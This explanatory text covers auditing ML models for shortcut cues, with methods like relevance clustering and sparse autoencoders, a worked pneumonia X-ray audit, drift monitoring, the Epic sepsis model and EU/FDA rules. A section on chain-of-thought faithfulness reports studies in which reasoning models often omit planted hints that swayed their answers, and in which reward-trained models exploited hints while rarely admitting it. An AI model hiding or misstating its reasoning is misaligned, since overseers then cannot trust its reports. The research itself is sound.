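An auditor who has the training data can look for unsuspected cues by comparing thousands of heat maps. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin and colleagues used *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which divides the network's output among the pixels. It works backwards, with each unit passing its share to the units below in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and received contributions of 2 and 1, for example, it passes back 4 and 2. Their method for finding unusual strategies, *spectral relevance analysis*, has four steps:

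1. Compute a heat map for every picture in a class.
2. Shrink the heat maps to the same small size.
3. Group similar heat maps by spectral clustering, which links each map to others like it and looks for well-separated groups.
4. Use the gaps between successive eigenvalues, numbers that the clustering produces, to decide how many distinct groups there are. A person then inspects them.

For the older classifier that recognised horses by a source tag, the method found four groups of heat maps. One highlighted the horse and rider, one highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and two highlighted the tag, which appeared in different places in portrait and landscape pictures. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag. The researchers confirmed its effect by pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari, which the classifier then labelled "horse".

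The method also found a cue that the researchers had missed when inspecting the heat maps by eye. A deep network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding that the software added to make pictures square. In aeroplane pictures, this padding was usually plain blue because the edge of the picture was sky. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output.

These successes are consistent with the results on unknown cues, because Adebayo and colleagues' cause-for-concern measure used pictures without the cue, while Lapuschkin and colleagues had a whole dataset in which the cue was common. The clustering also depends on which part of the picture a network relies on. The tag formed clear groups because it appeared in only a few places, but a cue that moved around the picture might not form a group at all. A person still has to recognise what each group has in common.

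### Proposing cues and testing them

For text, a language model can suggest the cues. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe an automated method that separates a cue's presence in the data from a model's use of it. The method has five steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
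2. Language models check and repair the code, and the system merges patterns that are nearly the same.
3. The system tests whether each pattern is associated with a label in one part of the data, corrects for the number of tests, and keeps only patterns whose association also appears in another part.
4. It looks at examples where the pattern is present but its associated label is wrong. If the classifier does not choose that label unusually often, the system drops the pattern.
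5. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. The code verifies that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.

The last step measures how the edit changes the classifier's probability for the associated label:

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

A cue counts as used if its removal lowers this probability by more than 0.03 on average and the drop is statistically significant.

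On MultiNLI, the method selected ten cues, including three forms of word overlap, negation in the hypothesis and the length of the hypothesis. It confirmed that BERT used nine of them and that RoBERTa, a similar network with more extensive pretraining, used six. One cue was "always" or "every" in the premise combined with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. The odds of a contradiction were about ten times as high when this cue was present, but the method did not confirm that either network used it. A strong correlation in the data is not enough to show that a model has learned a shortcut.

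Film reviews served as a check against false alarms. Words such as "terrible" predict a review's sentiment because they express it, so replacing one without changing the sentiment should make little difference. The system had enough examples to test five such cues in one collection of reviews and eight in another, and it confirmed none of them.

The confirmed cues also helped improve the models. Using them to define groups in MultiNLI raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from about 52% to 65%. On CivilComments, last-layer retraining with the automatically defined groups raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, close to the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues had obtained with hand-labelled groups. A simpler search for words associated with toxic comments found only insults, not the identity groups.

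The MultiNLI result is weaker evidence of discovery than it appears, because papers have described the dataset's cues since 2018 and the language model may have been trained on those papers. On CivilComments, the method recovered six of the eight identity groups but missed "male" and "female". It can find only patterns that can be written as a short piece of code, which excludes most cues of topic or style. In a check of 100 accepted edits, six no longer had the correct label. An edit can also remove several cues at once, so Δp may overstate the effect of any one of them.

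### Removing a cue from inside a network

An auditor can also look for cues in a network's internal features. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so reading units one by one is rarely informative. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these mixed signals. It rewrites a list of internal values x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

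x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a direction, which researchers call a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. The list b is fixed, and ε is the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training minimises the error plus a penalty on the activations,

‖ε‖² + λ · Σᵢ |fᵢ|

so that most features are inactive for any given input. Ideally, each feature then responds to one thing that a person can describe.

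Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such features to remove a gender cue from a classifier. It was based on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and had to tell the biographies of professors from those of nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so there were no exceptions to learn from. The researchers removed the cue as follows:

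1. They estimated how much each feature affected the classifier's accuracy and kept the 67 with the largest effects.
2. For each one, they read the texts that activated it most strongly and looked at which words it made more likely. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to the profession, including some that promoted female-associated words.
3. They set those 55 features to zero.
4. In a second version, they also trained the classifier further on the original data.

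The test used biographies with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table's gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% means the answer did not depend on gender.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
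| 55 individual units removed, chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The method worked almost as well as training on balanced data, without using any labelled exceptions. People supplied the missing information by judging which features were relevant. Removing individual units worked much less well, even though the researchers chose those units using balanced data.

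The researchers knew which cue to look for because they had created the gender imbalance themselves. They also needed balanced data, which an auditor might not have, to verify that the correction had worked. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the task with a faster method, again with gender as the cue, and reports comparable results with fewer features.

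### Whether the features are the ones the model uses

Researchers have since become more cautious about what sparse autoencoders reveal. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) review 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and argue that a feature can be easy to describe, or useful for prediction, without being part of the computation that produces the model's answer. They discuss an experiment in which editing a model's internal values changed its answer through a route that had been inactive, so the result did not show how the unedited model reached its answer. They also cite tests in which features from models with random weights scored about as well as features from trained models on some measures of interpretability.

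These objections matter less for the gender experiment, whose main evidence is how the classifier behaved on balanced biographies after the edit, than for an auditor who concludes from a list of features that a model is safe. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, a general feature can stay inactive when a more specialised one has taken over part of its role, so an inactive "gender" feature would not prove that the model doesn't use gender.

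Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured a similar problem in a toy model that squeezed 32 known features into eight internal values and represented 22 of the features well. Researchers often count a feature as found if a direction in the autoencoder's dictionary closely matches it. In a poorly trained autoencoder, 17 of the 22 matching directions never became active when their feature was present, compared with two in a well-trained one. Some of these inactive directions could still change the model's output when Bal activated them artificially, so an auditor could have used them to steer the model but not to monitor it for those features.

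Bal then tested an autoencoder for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with 83 concepts. Only seven concepts closely matched one of the autoencoder's features, and one of those features was inactive when its concept was present. Seven matches are too few to estimate how often this failure occurs in real models. The other 76 concepts had no close match, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to find a particular cue with an autoencoder.

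A developer can avoid some of this uncertainty by building a new classifier from the readable features. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) did this for detectors of AI-written text. A language model described each feature, and the researchers kept only features whose descriptions predicted their activity well. They then fitted a logistic regression to these features, so that an auditor could list the cues behind any decision.

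On one test set from new sources, the best readable classifier, which used features from a general language model, had an AUC of 95.3%, compared with 85.6% for a conventional neural detector. A readable classifier built from the neural detector's own features had an AUC of only 82.4%, so it shared the detector's weakness on new sources. The cues in the best classifier explain its own decisions, but the neural detector may use different ones.

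### Whether stated reasoning names the cue

Language models that write out their reasoning might simply name the cue they used. Researchers test this by planting a hint in a multiple-choice question. They first record the model's answer without the hint, then add something like "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is not the model's original answer. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it. The researchers then check whether the reasoning mentions the hint:

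acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites 2025 experiments of this kind by Chen and colleagues, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six types of hint. Some hints appealed to authority, while others placed the answer in metadata or in code that appeared to grade the question. Among the 10,276 answers that the hints changed, the share in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this share better than the number of parameters did.

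These rates depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. Young compared three ways of classifying the same answers, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a person who read only the final answer would usually see no mention of it. A keyword count can also include cases where a model mentions the hint but rejects it.

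Even a low acknowledgement rate could help an auditor who reads many answers. If omissions were random and a model acknowledged the cue 25% of the time, ten affected answers would have a 94% chance of including at least one acknowledgement. But omissions depend on the cue. In Young's tests, models acknowledged 53.9% of hints that appealed to authority or the user's opinion, but only 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency. Young also reports that when Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward models for exploiting hints, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. At a rate of 2%, ten answers would have only an 18% chance of including an acknowledgement.

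*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful to how it reached its answer even if it doesn't mention the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) notes that a hint might cause an obvious error in the reasoning or a slight bias that builds up over many steps. The paper distinguishes these cases by restarting the model from different points in its reasoning and measuring how the answers change. An auditor could find an obvious error but might miss a slight bias, because every step could look reasonable.

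## Auditing a model before and after deployment

An auditor who suspects that a network relies on a particular cue can often confirm it by inspecting the network, but inspection rarely reveals a cue that nobody suspects. An audit must therefore also cover the source of the data, the model's behaviour in new places and its performance after release. How much of this an auditor can do depends on what the developer provides.

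### What an auditor can do with each kind of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between access to a model's answers, access to its internals, and access to information about how the developer built it.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Run test sets, edit inputs, search for failures by trial and error |
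| White-box | Weights, internal values and gradients, and the ability to train the model further | Search for failures using gradients, inspect internal features |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, deployment details, the developer's own test results | Examine the data and methods, design targeted tests, trace failures to their source |

An auditor can prove that a model has a failure by querying it, but without further assumptions, no finite number of queries is enough to prove that it has none. Access to the model's weights makes the search for failures more efficient, because the auditor can use gradients to find which changes to an input will affect the answer most.

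Auditors looking for shortcuts especially need access to the training data, because whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the data and the place of use as well as on the network. By querying a network or inspecting its weights, an auditor may find that it responds to a metal marker on an X-ray, but cannot tell whether the marker accompanied pneumonia in training or whether that link came from one hospital's habits. If all the auditor's test images come from the developer, they probably contain the same link. Casper and colleagues warn that test data can reinforce a dataset's biases in this way.

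Developers may refuse such access because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run tests remotely on the developer's servers, work at the developer's offices, or accept confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors.

### A worked audit

In the following invented example, a company has trained a network on X-rays from three hospitals to detect pneumonia, and a fourth hospital wants to use it. The network's AUC on held-out images is 0.88. The auditor has the weights, the data and the records, and starts by tracing where the images and labels came from.

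| Hospital | X-rays | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 30% |
| B | 40,000 | 5% |
| C | 20,000 | 10% |

Predicting from the hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.73 on these images, so part of the network's 0.88 may reflect differences between the hospitals, as in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues. The records also show that software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and the labels may contain its errors. Tracing the data can rule out some cues. If all three hospitals had used the same make of scanner, for instance, the network could not have used the make as a cue. But the records may be incomplete, and they do not show which of the remaining cues the network uses.

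Next, the auditor lists candidate cues by asking staff at all four hospitals about their equipment and routines. Their answers suggest breathing tubes, image contrast, the patient's age and a marker that staff place on portable X-rays. Working practices also belong on the list. Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine*, cite a system that diagnosed hip fractures mainly from patients' traits and details of hospital procedure, almost regardless of the X-ray itself. To look for cues that nobody mentioned, the auditor blacks out the lungs in hospital A's X-rays and trains a separate network on what remains. Its AUC is 0.66, so something outside the lungs predicts the label even within one hospital. An AUC near 0.5 would have been evidence against any easily learned cue outside the lungs, but not against one inside the lung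 area.

The auditor then has the company retrain the network three times, leaving out a different hospital each time. The AUC at the omitted hospital is 0.78, 0.80 and 0.76. The original network scores 0.77 on 1,000 X-rays from the fourth hospital, but only 100 of them show pneumonia, so the true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.71 to 0.83. These results rule out the worst case, in which the network only recognises hospitals, but these tests cannot detect reliance on a cue that works at every hospital, as breathing tubes might.

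To test specific cues, the auditor edits them in and out of the pictures and calculates

effect of cue = average of [f(x with cue) − f(x without cue)]

where f is the predicted probability of pneumonia. Adding the portable marker to 500 X-rays of healthy lungs raises the average prediction from 12% to 31%. A blank patch of the same size raises it to only 13%, so the marker is responsible and not the editing. Yet removing the marker from portable X-rays lowers the average by only 4 points. The network may hardly need the marker, or it may get the same information from the portable scanner's contrast, so the auditor has to change both together to find out. A small effect rules out strong reliance on one cue only while the others stay as they are. Breathing tubes are harder to test this way, because software that fills in the picture behind a tube may also remove signs of disease.

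The company also trains ten copies of the network with different random seeds. All ten have an AUC between 0.87 and 0.88 on ordinary held-out images, but adding the marker raises the prediction by 2 points in one copy and 25 in another. The network can therefore reach this AUC without relying much on the marker, and the company can switch to the copy that relies on it least. The auditor must repeat the earlier tests on that copy with new images, because it may rely more on something else. Even if all ten copies had responded to the marker in the same way, it could still have been a shortcut.

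The next step is to inspect the model's internals. Casper and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a chatbot that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. Sample conversations can reveal cases of this but cannot show that it never happens. It would be stronger evidence if a classifier could not predict the user's politics from the chatbot's internal activations. The auditor of the X-ray network trains a classifier to identify the hospital from the network's internal features, and it is correct 90% of the time. The information is therefore available to the network, although the last layer might ignore it. Heat maps cannot establish whether the network uses the information, because they may highlight a cue that it does not use. Even if the hospital classifier had failed, a different kind of classifier might have succeeded.

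Finally, the auditor sets conditions for use. The hospital may use the network only for adults and only with the types of scanner in the tests, and it must choose the alarm threshold using its own X-rays. A radiologist still reads every image. The network abstains when its confidence is low, although this will not prevent confident mistakes caused by a misleading cue. The hospital must repeat the tests after it buys a scanner, installs an update or changes its rules on who gets a portable X-ray. These conditions rule out untested uses, but they do not reduce the network's reliance on its cues, and they work only if staff notice changes.

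### Monitoring without labels

After release, the most direct check is to compare the network's answers with the true labels, but these often arrive late or never. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) points out that a diagnosis may take weeks or months and that paying experts to label images is expensive. If software reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, its answers can no longer be compared with human reports. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* therefore proposes that radiologists read a random sample of these X-rays.

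If the software wrongly clears 1% of patients, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one error. But if the errors occur mainly in the 2% of patients for whom a cue fails, only about six of the 300 will come from that group. A hospital that knows which cues are suspect can include more of those patients in its sample.

Using a model can also change the labels. If a warning leads a doctor to treat a patient in time to prevent the predicted illness, the warning will look like a false alarm. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) calls such treatments confounding medical interventions.

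Without labels, a hospital can monitor its data for *drift*, a systematic change from an earlier period. A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It converts each image x into a list of numbers φ(x) and compares the averages of two sets:

MMD² = ‖average φ(x) of earlier images − average φ(x) of recent images‖²

A program tests whether the difference is larger than chance would produce by repeatedly pooling the two sets, splitting them at random and recalculating the difference.

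Kore and colleagues applied this kind of test to 239,235 chest X-rays that a hospital system in Ontario took before and after COVID-19 arrived. The test detected the first wave after a delay. The average AUC of a network for detecting 14 conditions hardly changed, so by that measure the drift in the input had not made the network fail. The test could also miss substantial changes when samples were small. When the researchers increased the share of male patients, the test could detect a 40% increase with 4,000 images in each set, but with 500 it detected none of the increases they tried. A small radiology provider might need months to collect 4,000 chest X-rays.

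A drift monitor can raise an alarm over a change that cannot affect the model's answers. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) showed this with two public X-ray networks. The last layer of each network computes Wh + b from a list of internal features h, so adding a change δ to h leaves every output the same if Wδ = 0. This was true of 1,013 of the 1,024 independent directions in which the features could change. When the researchers shifted the features only along these directions, a monitor of the features raised an alarm in all six tests, while a monitor of the outputs raised none.

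The researchers also altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring them or changing their contrast. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. The change in average predicted probability best predicted one measure of error, while a feature monitor best predicted losses in AUC. The alterations were artificial, and neither network reached the minimum accuracy they had set in advance.

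A monitor may not raise an alarm when a shortcut fails. Suppose a network predicts pneumonia with 90% confidence when it sees the marker for a portable scanner, and predicts no pneumonia with 97.5% confidence when the marker is absent. The hospital then starts using portable scanners for routine checks and sends more of its sickest patients to the radiology department.

| | Pneumonia among 200 X-rays with marker | Pneumonia among 800 X-rays without marker | Accuracy | Average confidence |
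|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 180 | 20 | 96% | 96% |
| After the change | 40 | 160 | 68% | 96% |

The numbers of markers and pneumonia cases stay the same, and so do the network's answers and confidence, so monitoring the outputs cannot detect the failure. Monitoring the images might, because diseased lungs now often appear without the marker, but the monitor would have to distinguish that combination from all the other variation between X-rays.

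### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, the health-records company Epic Systems released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare Innovation, a trade publication, Epic had based the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. The model was a form of logistic regression, not a deep network, but outside tests revealed similar problems.

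Epic's fact sheet listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. Researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, then tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019, 7% of which involved sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 in that test.

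*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research in which the Epic model, at standard alert thresholds, caught 33% of admitted patients with sepsis, and 12% of its alerts were correct. At those rates, the model would catch 23 of the about 70 patients with sepsis in 1,000 hospitalisations, miss the other 47, and raise about 170 false alarms.

Part of the gap in AUC comes from the labels. Epic defined sepsis by billing codes. One of the Michigan researchers called this imprecise in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, but added that Epic's analysis was not wrong. A shortcut is another likely cause, because the model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors often order once they suspect an infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and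 colleagues, 2026) lists this among the possible reasons for the poor results. The Michigan researchers excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened, so the model's score benefited less from detecting treatment that had already begun.

Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that a higher threshold, which reduces false alarms, would suit doctors and nurses better. A higher threshold could make the alerts more useful, but it would not change the AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. The drop from 0.76–0.83 to 0.63 compares the developer's tests with an independent one, so it is not evidence that the model got worse over time at any one hospital.

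Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. The researchers then counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a blood lactate test or a culture. The new version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, which suggests that it does more than detect a doctor's suspicions. The original's AUC fell more.

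Even the new version needed local testing. The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 out of 100 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. The alerts might also have inflated the accuracy figures, because the researchers' definition of sepsis includes orders for cultures and antibiotics, which an alert can prompt. The rate of sepsis did not change significantly after the new version arrived, which makes large inflation less likely, although all four health systems had already been using alerts from the original. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the original version.

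### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. Developers must also state the system's level of accuracy in its instructions and make it as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those in its environment (European Commission, *Article 15*).

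These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment dated 8 July 2026, attributes this to delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the article now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Medical devices are in the second group, and the law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that they remain subject to the high-risk rules after the amendment. However, the Commission may limit duties that duplicate equally protective product law.

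Complying with Article 15 of the EU AI Act would not reliably reveal a shortcut. The article does not specify how to measure accuracy, so a developer might rely on a held-out test. Its requirement that systems perform consistently seems to cover a shortcut that fails at a new hospital, but someone has to discover the failure first. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in the article's robustness provisions.

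Official standards could eventually fill in the details, and the Act presumes that a system conforming to them meets the corresponding requirements. But by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which has since updated its timeline. The Act also requires developers to look for biases likely to affect health and safety, and this search could reveal a shortcut if they interpret "bias" broadly.

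Medical device law in the EU and the United States already requires risk management, validation and surveillance after sale, but the methods and rigour of evaluations varied in 2022, according to Petersen and colleagues. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance for AI devices that covers the whole life of a product (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). The guidance encourages developers to validate devices on representative populations, address bias and monitor for drift, according to *AI as health care*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

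Other FDA guidance, finalized in August 2025, lets manufacturers update an AI device without a new application for each change if the change falls under a predetermined plan (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). To guard against shortcuts, such a plan would need to require repeating the stress tests after every update.

Validation at representative hospitals could expose a cue that works at only some of them, but not one that works at all of them. Monitoring for drift could miss a failure like the one in the portable-marker example. Many devices get less scrutiny than this. *From Algorithm to Bedside* cites an analysis in which the FDA had authorised most AI devices based on retrospective, single-site studies. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare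 AI models had plans for surveillance after release. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that 58.1% of hospitals in a national US sample monitored their models after introducing them in 2024, but that most of those hospitals did not check continuously for drift.

### Whether outcome testing is enough

Some people argue that auditors should judge a model by its results and do not need to understand how it works. Google took a similar position in 2021 while lobbying on the draft AI Act, in a passage quoted by Casper and colleagues. It claimed that there will always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues more narrowly that auditors should have at least black-box access. Querying a system is easy, works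 for any design, and shows how that particular system behaves. Similarly, doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands because trials have shown that they work. The Epic case also supports judging models by their results, because the Michigan researchers found the model's poor performance by comparing its scores with what happened to patients.

The main objection is that test results apply only to conditions like those in the test. A shortcut can stop working the day a hospital buys a new scanner, even though human biology changes little. Results also depend on how the tester counts predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the second Epic model had an AUC of 0.86 when each hospitalisation counted once, but only 0.62 when each prediction counted separately. The Michigan results did not appear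 until three years after Epic released the original model. To explain them, researchers needed to know that the model's inputs included antibiotics and that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, neither of which they could have learned from the model's scores alone.

Nobody can yet fully explain how a large network reaches its answers, so requiring such an explanation would rule out nearly every model. It is more realistic to require developers to explain how they collected the data, which helps an auditor choose which cases to test. In the worked example, the auditor would then test the network on pneumonia patients without breathing tubes and on portable X-rays of healthy lungs.
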